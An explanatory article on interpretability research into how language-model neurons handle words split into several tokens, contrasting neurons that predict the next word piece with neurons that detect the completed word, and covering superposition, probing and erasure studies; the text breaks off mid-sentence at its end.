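# Neurons that predict the next piece of a word and neurons that represent the word

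## Background: tokens, words, and what a neuron reads and writes

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Tokens are the items of a fixed vocabulary that the model's developers choose before training. A common word is usually one token, but a rarer word is often split into several. In some models, for example, "stragglers" is three tokens, st|rag|glers.

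The network turns input tokens into a prediction using many small units called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, have found two kinds of neuron that help process words split into several tokens. One kind fires when the last piece of a word has arrived, and the other makes the next piece of a word more likely. A neuron that makes "rag" more likely after "st" need not carry any information about people who lag behind, though either kind can look like "the neuron for stragglers". Telling the two kinds apart requires a few facts about how these models work.

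### Why words come in pieces

No list of whole words covers a language. Around 2015, translation systems typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle a name or new compound outside the list. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted a compression method called byte pair encoding to this problem in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, and most language models since have used it or a similar method.

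The method starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Each merge adds one symbol, so the number of merges fixes the size of the vocabulary. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The procedure first joins "r" to the mark that ends a word, then "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w", then "e" to the final "r". It then splits "lower", which was not among the four words, as low|er.

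That split happens to fall where a grammarian would put it, but the procedure doesn't ensure this, because it counts frequencies and has no access to meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, splits "patrolling" into pat|rolling. Both pieces are English words, but neither is "patrol" or "-ing". The same tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n|ort|he|astern, and it splits "Hawaii" into two tokens with a capital letter and four without. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of models built at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example st|rag|glers. The word "rag" is unrelated in meaning to "stragglers", "glers" is not a word, and "st" begins hundreds of words.

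*Evaluating Morphological Plausibility of Subword Tokenization via Statistical Alignment with Morpho-Syntactic Features* (2026) reports that Unigram, a method that starts with many candidate pieces and prunes them, generally matches grammatical structure more closely than byte pair encoding does. But subword tokenizers are all designed for compression and efficient modelling, as *The Morphemic Origin of Zipf's Law* (2025) argues, so their pieces only sometimes approximate morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words.

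Bad splits seem to hurt performance less than one might expect. Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, scored how well token boundaries match morpheme boundaries and compared the scores with the performance of five models on seven tasks. The scores explained little of the variation in performance. Plausibly, training makes up for bad splits, in which case something inside the model has to recover "patrolling" from "pat" and "rolling".

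### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce as the standard architecture. Only a few of the parts matter here. The embedding replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and to tens of thousands in some large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at every token position. A stack of layers follows. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward block), and each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

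r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stream after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is what attention adds, m⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the MLP block adds, and r⁽⁰⁾ is the embedding.

The stream does no processing of its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, where whatever a block adds stays available to later blocks unless one of them cancels it. Researchers use "read" to mean only that a block takes a linear projection of the stream, and "write" to mean only that it adds a vector to the stream.

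Attention moves information between positions, and in these models only from earlier positions to later ones. It lets the stream at "glers" contain the information that "st" and "rag" came before. The MLP block works on each position separately, so a neuron at "glers" can tell "stragglers" from other words ending in "glers" only if attention has already brought information about the earlier pieces to that position.

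### What one neuron computes

Most of a transformer's neurons, in the sense that matters here, are the hidden units of its MLP blocks. A block typically has four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 and other models of its generation, a neuron computes

activation = σ(w_in · x + b)

vector added to the stream = activation × w_out

Here x is the stream at the current position, normalized to a standard scale. The input weights w_in are a vector with as many entries as x, and the dot product w_in · x is large when x points in roughly the direction of w_in. The bias b is a fixed offset added to this product. The function σ leaves large positive sums nearly unchanged and turns negative ones into zero or close to zero. Suppose b is −2 and σ leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A stream with w_in · x = 5 then gives an activation of 3, and one with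 w_in · x = 1 gives 0, so the neuron writes nothing.

A neuron with a strongly negative bias therefore seldom fires. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that the 1 to 5 percent of neurons that recur across models with different random starting weights typically have such biases. These neurons were also unusually easy to interpret.

The output weights w_out do not depend on the input, so the text affects how much of this vector the neuron adds but not its direction.

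Recent models complicate the picture a little. Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen use gated neurons, which have two reading vectors in place of one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the formula (without biases) as

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish behaves much like σ above. Since w_in · x can be negative, so can the activation, and the neuron then subtracts w_out from the stream. A gated neuron can therefore raise a set of tokens in one context and lower the same set in another. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes the token "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses "when" if its activation is positive. The older formula is good enough for most of the reasoning about split words, but in a current model one has to check the sign.

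Single neurons have proved more useful to study than many researchers expected, even though many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that would reproduce how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce it almost perfectly, with every other MLP neuron fixed at its average activation. That set is roughly as small as those found with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's internal vectors into more interpretable parts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start from the view that most neurons mix several concepts, and they separate these concepts by splitting up the weight vectors.

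### From the stream to the next token

After the last layer the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, one can separate out a single neuron's share. Leaving normalization aside,

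W_U (rest of stream + activation × w_out) = W_U (rest of stream) + activation × W_U w_out

The vector W_U w_out is the neuron's direct logit effect. It has one entry per token and depends only on the weights, so computing it doesn't require running the model. For example, if a neuron's entry for "rag" is 1.5, its other entries are near zero, and its activation is 2, the neuron raises the logit of "rag" by 3. This multiplies the odds of "rag" against any other token by e³, or about 20.

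In a one-layer model, a neuron's only effect, apart from normalization, is its direct effect on the logits. Elhage, Hume and colleagues used this fact to check their interpretations of neurons. One neuron fired on base64, which encodes data as jumbled letters and digits. It directly raised the logits of tokens that look like fragments of jumbled mixed-case strings and lowered those of common English words, as one would expect of a base64 neuron.

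In deeper models, later layers also read what an early neuron writes, and W_U w_out leaves out the effects that pass through those layers. An early neuron may therefore be important even if its highest-scoring tokens look like a random list.

A neuron can also affect the output through normalization, even in the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the final layer of a GPT-2 model that had some of the largest weights in the network, but whose direct effect on the logits was almost the same for every token. When they increased its activation, the residual stream grew in size, so the normalization step divided it by a larger number and the logits moved closer together. This spread the probability more evenly across the tokens but hardly changed their ranking.

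### The offset between reading and predicting

At each position, the model has read every token up to and including the current one, and it must predict the next. This holds both when it processes a prompt and when it generates text, where each token it produces becomes its next input. Every piece of a word therefore appears twice, first as a prediction target and one step later as input.

| What has been read | What must be predicted | Whole word seen? |
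|---|---|---|
| the text before the word | st | no |
| … st | rag | no |
| … st, rag | glers | no |
| … st, rag, glers | whatever follows the word | yes |

The model has read all of "stragglers" only in the last row, when none of its pieces are left to predict. A neuron that fires there can add to the stream the information that this word has just appeared, which later layers may use to interpret the sentence or choose a verb. Combining the pieces in this way is called detokenization. A neuron that helps predict the rest of the word has to act in an earlier row. Elhage, Hume and colleagues describe a neuron in a model's last layer that fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, as part of what they call retokenization, the conversion of a word back into its tokens.

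The model may have information about which word it is reading or writing even where the third column has a "no". Feucht and colleagues make a similar point about names. A model usually cannot connect "Space" with Seattle before it has read "Needle", because the text might be about the Space Station or *Space Jam*. But after "The", "E" and "iff", it may be able to identify the Eiffel Tower. In a sentence about the last runners in a marathon, "st" might be enough to identify "stragglers", and a model writing that sentence might have computed something about the word before producing any of it. The table records what the model has read, not what it has worked out from the context, which is much harder to establish.

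### Two questions about any neuron

A neuron's input weights and bias (and its gate, in newer models) determine what makes it fire. Researchers usually investigate this by running a large amount of text through the model and collecting the places where the neuron's activation is high. The output weights determine what the neuron does when it fires. To study this, researchers examine its direct logit effect, or change its activation by hand and observe how the model's output changes.

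The answers can differ. The neuron in the last layer fires on "st" and promotes "rag", so a list of the places where it fires would have little in common with a list of the tokens it promotes. Neither list alone would indicate the word "stragglers".

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to measure the gap between what a neuron reads and what it writes. For each neuron in a 16-layer model, it found the passage that activated the neuron most and checked whether the next token in that passage was also the token that the neuron's output weights favoured most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11 the match rate rose to about 3.5 percent, against 0.0004 percent for a random guess. The test is strict, since it uses a single passage per neuron and counts only the top token out of some 270,000.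 The lower layers may also write in a form that the unembedding matrix does not decode. The low match rate therefore does not show that a neuron's input and output are unrelated, but it is a good reason not to infer one from the other.

Gerstner and Schütze compared the weights directly in 12 more recent models. In the early and middle layers, neurons tend to write something similar to what they read. In the last few layers the tendency reverses, and more neurons write something opposed to what they read. A neuron that fires when "again" is a likely next token may therefore make "again" less likely.

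Avrahamy and colleagues point out that different inputs can fire the same neuron for different reasons, but the neuron writes its whole output vector whenever it fires. If the neuron that fires on "st" also fires on an unrelated token, with an activation of the same sign, it will promote "rag" there too.

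## Neurons that respond once a word has been read

A word-detecting neuron fires when the model reads the last token of a particular word or phrase. For example, some tokenizers split "Trending" into Trend|ing. A neuron that detects this word should fire at "ing" if the previous token was "Trend". It should not fire at "Trend", at an "ing" that follows some other token, or at the "y" of Trend|y. Its activation therefore has to depend on two tokens at different positions.

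### How a neuron combines two tokens

When the model reads "ing", the embedding puts that token's identity into the residual stream at the current position, along the token-identity direction for "ing". The identity of "Trend" is one position earlier, where neurons at "ing" can't read it, so an attention head has to copy it over. A previous-token head, which attends mostly to the preceding position, reads the stream there, multiplies what it reads by its own weights, and adds the result to the stream at "ing". The multiplication makes the copy point in a different direction from the one that marks "Trend" as the current token. This new direction, the previous-token direction for "Trend", lets later blocks distinguish "Trend" followed by "ing" from "ing" followed by "Trend".

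A neuron can then read both directions at once. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe this route for the phrase "social security", where the neuron reads "social" from a previous-token head and "security" from the current token's embedding.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the two directions for "Trending" are perpendicular, and that the stream has a component of 1 along each direction if the right token is there and 0 if it is not. The neuron has a weight of 1 on each direction and a bias of −1.5, and σ turns negative sums into zero:

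activation = σ(1 × [current token is "ing"] + 1 × [previous token is "Trend"] − 1.5)

| Tokens read | "ing" now | "Trend" before | Sum with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, ing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trend, y | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| walk, ing | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| walk, ed | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The neuron fires only if both pieces are present, so it computes a logical AND. Any bias between −1 and −2 gives the same pattern, and −1.5 leaves equal room for error on either side.

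A unit needs a threshold to respond to the whole word but not to either piece alone. Without one, it adds up contributions, so its value for "Trend" followed by "ing" equals its value for "Trend" alone, plus its value for "ing" alone, minus its value when neither is present. If those three values are zero, the value for the whole word is zero too.

A vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens has to fit into a stream of perhaps 1,000 dimensions, so real directions cannot all be perpendicular. Suppose the direction for "ings" overlaps with that for "ing" by 0.3. Then Trend|ings gives 1 + 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.2, and the neuron does not fire. With an overlap of 0.7, the sum is 0.2, and the neuron fires on the wrong word. A more negative bias would prevent this but also weaken the response to "Trending".

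A three-token word requires either a third direction, for the token two positions back, or an intermediate step in which the model combines the first two tokens and attention passes on the result. Experiments on twelve models in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) also support the process in the example, in which attention carries the earlier token and the MLP block combines it with the current one.

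### Where attention looks for the earlier piece

The example assumes that the head always copies the token just before the current one. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) examined the first attention layer of GPT-2 small in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, mainly by analysing its weights rather than running the model.

An attention head gives every earlier position a score, and softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. In GPT-2's first layer, the input at each position is simply a token embedding e plus a position embedding p, divided by a normalizing factor s. One can therefore multiply out the score that position i gives to position j. Of the six resulting terms, three matter most for combining pieces of words:

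(e_i W e_j) / (s_i s_j) + (p_i W p_j) / (s_i s_j) + (b p_j) / s_j

where W and b are a matrix and a vector belonging to the head.

The first term depends on which two tokens are involved and, apart from the normalizing factors, not on their positions. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and ranked all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary as candidates for the earlier one. For "iens", the top two in head 7 were "sap" and "Al", which give "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "tarian", the top token in head 4 was "Liber". For "Jackson", the top three in head 7 were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

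To go beyond examples, they compared these rankings with counts of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of web text. On their measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every pair found in the text ranks above every pair not found there. Head 7 scored 0.88 on average. The other eleven heads ranged from 0.29 to 0.81, so only some of them favour tokens that often appear next to each other. Head 1, which scored 0.40, ranks copies of the current token highest, which does not help join "sap" to "iens".

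One of the two position terms rises steadily along the text and the other rises and falls in waves. After softmax, they direct most of the attention to the last few positions. On real text, head 7 behaved much as expected from the weights, but head 1 did not, because its attention to identical tokens outweighs the effect of position.

So a head like this attends to tokens that are both close by and frequent partners of the current token. In the invented example, the component along the previous-token direction would depend on the head's attention instead of being fixed at 1. If the head gives "Trend" 0.9 of its attention, the sum is 1 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.4 and the neuron fires, but if it gives 0.4, the sum is −0.1 and the neuron does not fire. Part of the selection would then happen in attention, before any neuron is involved.

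This evidence concerns one layer of a 12-layer model, and it shows where attention goes but not what the neurons do with the result. The pairs include ordinary names and phrases as well as split words. Kamoda and colleagues also point out a gap in their account. A word that is already a single token needs no combining, so something should switch off the attention to its neighbours, but they did not find out what.

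### The first examples

Elhage and colleagues found the Trend|ing neuron in 2022 in an early layer of one of Anthropic's models. It fires on "ing" as the last token of "Trending", and it was one of many early neurons that seemed to respond to split words or compounds. Others responded to a single token in only one setting. One neuron fired on "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none fired on the English word. There were also separate neurons for the character "<" in Python code, chat logs and web markup. Elhage and colleagues concluded that many early neurons take part in detokenization, a term they introduced.

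These models, however, used an unusual activation function, the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each value by its softmax share within the layer. Large values then suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size, while a feature on a single neuron keeps its full size. This was meant to push features onto single neurons, and to some extent it worked. In models of up to 40 layers, human raters could quickly find a plausible explanation for about 60 percent of neurons, compared with about 35 percent in ordinary models. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress in interpreting neurons in the early layers of ordinary models, despite a lot of effort.

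The clearest early example of a word-detecting neuron therefore comes from a network designed to have neurons that are easy to interpret, and from an exploration that the researchers describe as neither rigorous nor systematic. Raters judged each neuron by the passages on which it fired most strongly, and the researchers later warned that further experiments had made them doubt whether those passages are a good guide to how the neuron behaves on other text.

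### Neurons for the current token and neurons for the previous one

Ordinary models have neurons that respond to one half of the combination. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) ran several hundred automatic tests on neurons that recur across GPT-2 models. Each test labels every token in a text yes or no, for example by whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label explains.

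The most common type was the single-token neuron, which fires roughly if and only if the current token is a particular word or piece of a word. Most of these neurons are in the first two layers, and many have near duplicates that respond to the same token. Some of the duplicates differ in how they respond to a token such as "an" when it is a whole word, begins a longer word (an|agram) or falls inside one (Gig|an|tism). The embedding already identifies the token, but Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it lacks room for everything worth storing about a token, and that these neurons extend it. Other researchers have found similar token detectors in Meta's OPT models.

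The team found the previous-token neurons by accident, when they noticed one that seemed to fire whenever the previous token contained a comma. They then shifted all the labels by one position, reran the tests and found many more such neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6 of a 24-layer model (counting from zero).

A single-token neuron for "ing" and a previous-token neuron for "Trend" would both fire at the end of "Trending". Neither detects the whole word, but someone who looked only at activations on "Trending" could mistake either for a neuron that does. Telling the three apart requires texts that contain one piece without the other.

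The neuron families that Gurnee and colleagues describe do not include word detectors. This is weak evidence that such neurons don't exist. The tests covered properties of single tokens, positions, grammar and topics, so they would probably have missed a neuron tuned to one particular pair of tokens. They also covered only the small share of neurons that recur across models.

### The compound-word study

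The 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues included the necessary controls. It used two-word phrases instead of split words, on the reasoning that both pose the same problem for the model. "Social security" means something that neither "social" nor "security" means alone, just as "Trending" means more than its last token.

The team started with the thousand most frequent pairs of alphabetical tokens in a large test corpus. They dropped pairs in which one word largely predicts the other, since that would make the task too easy, and then hand-picked 21 pairs whose meaning differs clearly from that of their parts. These included "prime factors", "living room", "credit card", "blood pressure" and "gene expression". For each phrase they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with its second word preceded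 by a different word. A neuron that responds to "factors" after any word would fail this test by firing on "risk factors", and one that responds to any word after "prime" would fail by firing on "prime minister".

They ran these passages through seven of EleutherAI's Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the last token of each passage. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the activations whether the phrase is present, and limited each probe to a small number of neurons. A probe limited to one neuron identifies the best single detector in a layer. They left out the first layer because the attention and MLP blocks in each Pythia layer run in parallel, so a first-layer neuron receives information only about the current token.

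For every phrase, the team found many neurons that separated it from the controls almost perfectly. If the study had ended there, this result would have looked like strong evidence for one neuron per phrase.

But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired on large numbers of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest model fired on "prime factors" and also on "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at the top 20 examples would have called it a German neuron and missed "prime factors".

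These neurons passed the controls, which ruled out neurons that respond to one of the two words. But the controls did not include the many other phrases that share neither word with the target.

The invented Trend|ing neuron shows how one neuron can come to respond to several phrases. If we add a weight of 1 for "Coven" as the current token and another for "International" as the previous one, and keep the bias at −1.5, the neuron fires on International|Coven as well as on Trend|ing. It also fires on the mixtures, "Trend" followed by "Coven" and "International" followed by "ing", but these hardly ever occur in real text, so the errors do the model little harm.

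Gurnee and colleagues took three neurons from one layer, each of which fired more on "social security" than on "social" or "security" in other contexts. Each also fired on unrelated inputs, some more strongly than on "social security". But the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost completely from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. They show similar plots for all 21 phrases in the 1-billion-parameter model.

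To see why adding helps, suppose that "social security" gives each of the three neurons an activation of 3, and that an unrelated phrase gives one of them 5 and the others 0. The unrelated phrase activates that one neuron more strongly, but its activations sum to only 5, compared with 9 for "social security". A later layer can use the sum directly. Each neuron adds its activation times its output weights to the stream, so if the three sets of output weights have a component in common, the stream's component in that direction grows with the sum.

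### Why words lend themselves to superposition

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, with each feature spread over several neurons and each neuron serving several features. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Most never occur, but the number of names, compounds and split words worth recognizing is still very large, and the biggest model in the study has only about 524,000 neurons.

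In superposition, features share neurons and so interfere with each other. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, only one feature is present, but it can be mistaken for another. A threshold handles this fairly easily, because the feature that is present produces a high value and the other a low one. In simultaneous interference, both features are present and their contributions add up. This is much harder to undo, because the same total could come from two features at normal strength or one at double strength.

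Phrases are an easier case. The last two tokens at any position form exactly one pair, so "social security" and "prime factors" can never both end there. A phrase is also either present or absent, depending only on whether the right two tokens are there. By contrast, a model has to judge whether a text is in French from many small clues, so the gap between yes and no is smaller for a feature like that.

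Each layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons. Suppose every phrase gets a group of three neurons, and no two phrases share more than one neuron. Each phrase then uses three pairs of neurons that no other phrase can use, and the layer contains about 2.1 million pairs, so there is room for nearly 700,000 phrases. If a phrase sets its three neurons to 1, the total is 3 for its own group and at most 1 for any other, so a threshold of 2 separates them. Three phrases present at once could imitate a fourth, but that many are never present at once. This count is an upper limit for an idealized scheme. Each neuron would have to respond to about a thousand phrases through a single set of input weights, and mixtures such as "International" followed by "ing" would become a serious problem long before the layer reached that limit.

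There is some evidence in the weights too. Gurnee and colleagues work through a small case in which n mutually exclusive features share two dimensions, as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius α. One neuron per feature has to return 1 for its own feature and 0 for all others, which requires

α² (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

With 5 features, the radius, which is also the size of each neuron's input weights, is about 1.2 and the bias is about −0.45. With 20 features, they are about 4.5 and −19.4. As the space gets more crowded, the weights grow and the biases become more negative. In all seven Pythia models, the early layers showed this combination of large input weights and strongly negative biases far more than the rest. The team took this as a sign that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers relies much more on superposition. But the small case has as many neurons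 as features, so it describes crowding in the stream, not the sharing of neurons, and the team acknowledges that something else could explain the weights.

Neurons might respond to many things even without superposition, if the model has no more features than neurons but stores them along directions that don't line up with single neurons. To test this, the team compared the best 50 neurons in a layer with the best 50 from a set of random mixtures of neurons. The single neurons predicted the phrases better, so they are not arbitrary axes. Usually one to five neurons stood out, followed by a long tail of weaker ones.

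A probe may also need three neurons because the feature combines three simpler ones. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron each for "living", "female" and "soccer player", without superposition. This seems less likely for "social security", because the same neurons also fire on unrelated phrases, but a probe's accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is correct. A probe also cannot show that later layers use the sum.

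### What is left of one neuron for one word

In ordinary models, a neuron that fires at the end of a word is usually one member of a small group, and it also belongs to many other groups. "The neuron for Trending" is a reasonable name for the neuron that responds most strongly to that word, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that "Trending" has occurred whenever the neuron fires. If the neuron also responds to a thousand other phrases, its firing is only weak evidence for any one of them.

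Gurnee and colleagues expected larger models to concentrate features on fewer neurons. This happened for some features, such as programming languages, but the number of neurons a probe needed for compound words stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest.

Even the softmax linear unit, which was meant to give each feature its own neuron, supports the idea that models depend on features sharing neurons. When Elhage and colleagues first used the unit alone, their models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. An extra normalization step restored the performance, but they came to believe that it did so partly by scaling up the small activations that the unit had suppressed, which let superposition back in.

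Findings like these led many researchers to give up on analysing neurons and try to separate the mixed features with sparse autoencoders instead. In 2026, Arora and colleagues replied that the case against neurons had rested partly on an unfair comparison. Earlier work on tracing circuits, the sets of units that together produce a behaviour, had often used the coordinates of the MLP block's output vector as its "neurons". The activations of the hidden units have a special status that those coordinates lack, because the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately. Switching to the hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

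A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap between circuits made of neurons and circuits made of autoencoder features. The method holds the model's nonlinear steps fixed at the values they take on a given input. The remaining computation is linear, so a single gradient calculation shows how much each neuron adds to the answer. This method produced the small circuit for subject-verb agreement described earlier. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error that autoencoders introduce.

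They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons for this example. The team used automatically written descriptions to pick out 23 of them and sort them into six groups, with labels such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant, which could change the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to change the answer from the capital to the name of the state.

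This result can be reconciled with the compound-word study because a circuit describes what happens on a particular kind of input. If a neuron responds to a thousand phrases, the other 999 are normally absent when the model answers a question about Dallas, so the neuron's role on that question can still be clear. None of the neurons in a small circuit needs to have a single meaning. Neither of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas. The description of one mentions mainly Houston, and the description of the other mentions various places in Texas.

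## What it takes to represent the whole word

The compound-word study found small groups of neurons whose summed activations pick out "social security", but it did not show that any later layer uses the sum. Saying that a neuron represents a word can mean several things. It may mean only that the neuron fires on the word. It may mean that a researcher can decode the word from the model's internal state, for example by using a classifier to identify "stragglers" from the vector at "glers". Or it may mean that later layers use this information to treat the pieces as one word, so that a model given st|rag|glers can connect it with people who lag behind. A word may be decodable even if no later layer uses that information, so these claims need different evidence.

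### Firing, decoding and use

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation into three levels. On the most permissive level, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The next level requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that other parts of the system could use. The signal leaving the retina contains information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process it much further before a simple readout could identify the object. On the strictest level, other parts of the system must actually use the state. Many neurons carry information about which way a field of dots is moving, but there is a stronger case that one particular brain area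 represents the motion, because intervening there changes a monkey's judgement of the direction.

Baker and colleagues do not consider the strictest level best for every purpose, but the most permissive level is too loose for split words. A neuron that fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next piece is more active than usual when "stragglers" is coming, so it carries some information about that word and would count as representing it. The most permissive level would therefore not distinguish this neuron from one that detects the finished word.

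Under a stricter definition, a state represents a word if it carries information about the whole word in a form that later computation uses for more than choosing the next token. The last condition excludes a neuron whose only effect is to make "rag" more likely.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes similar criteria for parts of language models. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps close versions of the first two criteria but drops the third, on the grounds that misrepresentation alone does not explain why a system fails. Mistakes are useful evidence whether or not the third criterion is required. If a model continues a text as though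 it had read a different word, later layers are probably using its internal state as a representation of that other word.

To show that a model uses an internal state, researchers have to change the state and observe the effect. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) ties what a state represents to its causal role, which includes both what produces it and what it produces. In activation patching, a common test of this role, researchers run the model on one input, save the value of an internal component, and insert it into a run on another input. If the model then behaves as though it had read the first input, the component carries information that later layers use. Researchers can also delete a component and check whether the model gets worse at tasks that depend on the word. They then need to compare the result with the effect of deleting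 something else of similar size, since almost any damage makes a model worse at something.

### Reading the word at its last token

The first step is decoding, since researchers must find information before they can test whether the model uses it. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 English words that Llama-2-7b splits into two to four tokens. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words, keeping pieces such as "ing" in their usual positions. A simple classifier then labelled each sequence as a word or nonword based on the four sequences with the most similar vectors at the last token. It did little better than chance in the first layers but reached 89 percent accuracy at layer 13 of 32.

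The classifier might have detected tokens that often occur together rather than whole words. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of the longer words, and accuracy fell to 61 percent. Most of the difference between words and nonwords therefore appears only once the word is complete. But the test doesn't show that the state identifies the specific word, only that it distinguishes words from nonwords.

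To test whether the state identifies the specific word, researchers took words that are normally single tokens and split them artificially, for example "cats" into ca|ts. They compared the state at "ts" with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80 percent of cases. The figure was about 40 percent for words split by a typo, such as two swapped letters.

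A word that the tokenizer always splits has no embedding of its own to compare with, so the team used Patchscopes, a technique in which the model itself decodes the vector. They gave the model a prompt to repeat a word twice, and in place of the word they inserted the vector from the last token of a split word such as un|h|appiness. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the original word in up to 64 percent of cases. For 77.4 percent of words, it succeeded with a vector from at least one layer.

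The remaining 22.6 percent of words were never decoded. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's internal vocabulary, but the vectors may instead represent them in a form that the prompt cannot extract. The successes are also ambiguous, because the model needs only a word's spelling to repeat it, so a vector that listed "un", "h" and "appiness" would pass the test.

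*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to newer models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, and to languages from English to Gujarati. It found that models often build a word in steps. For example, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into L|ay|la. The state at "ay" decodes as "Lay" in the first layer, and the state at "la" decodes as "Layla" in the fifth. A neuron that fires partway through a word may therefore be responding to an intermediate piece like "Lay", which many words share.

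### What happens to the pieces

Feucht and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict, from the vector at one position, the token at that position or up to three positions earlier. At the last token of a multi-token word, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. The same happened at the end of names such as "Star Wars", but not at "Star", where the name is incomplete. This suggests that the last token's state is more than a list of the word's pieces, because the pieces should stay easy to read from such a list.

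Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

The term needs some care, because Kaplan's team got the same model to spell out most words from the last token's vector, at layers not far from those where the probes fail. The vector must still contain information about the spelling in some form. Presumably it identifies the word and the model can recover the pieces from that, while a linear probe trained on ordinary tokens cannot.

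Feucht and colleagues also tried to use erasure to list the words a model knows. They scored each sequence of tokens by how much the probes' confidence in the right tokens dropped between layers 1 and 9, with drops inside the sequence raising the score and drops outside it lowering it. From 500 Wikipedia articles, this produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 45 percent were multi-token words or named entities. But the list contained fewer than 2 percent of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, which has a vocabulary four times as large, only 5 percent of the sequences were words or entities. Erasure is clear on average but is a poor test of whether a model represents a particular word.

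### Transplanting one word's state into another

Busigin and Pinter went beyond decoding by changing the model's state. Their study needs a standard for success, and they get one from words that the tokenizer can write as a single token. They run such a word through the model twice, once whole and once artificially split, and compare the residual streams at the end of the word:

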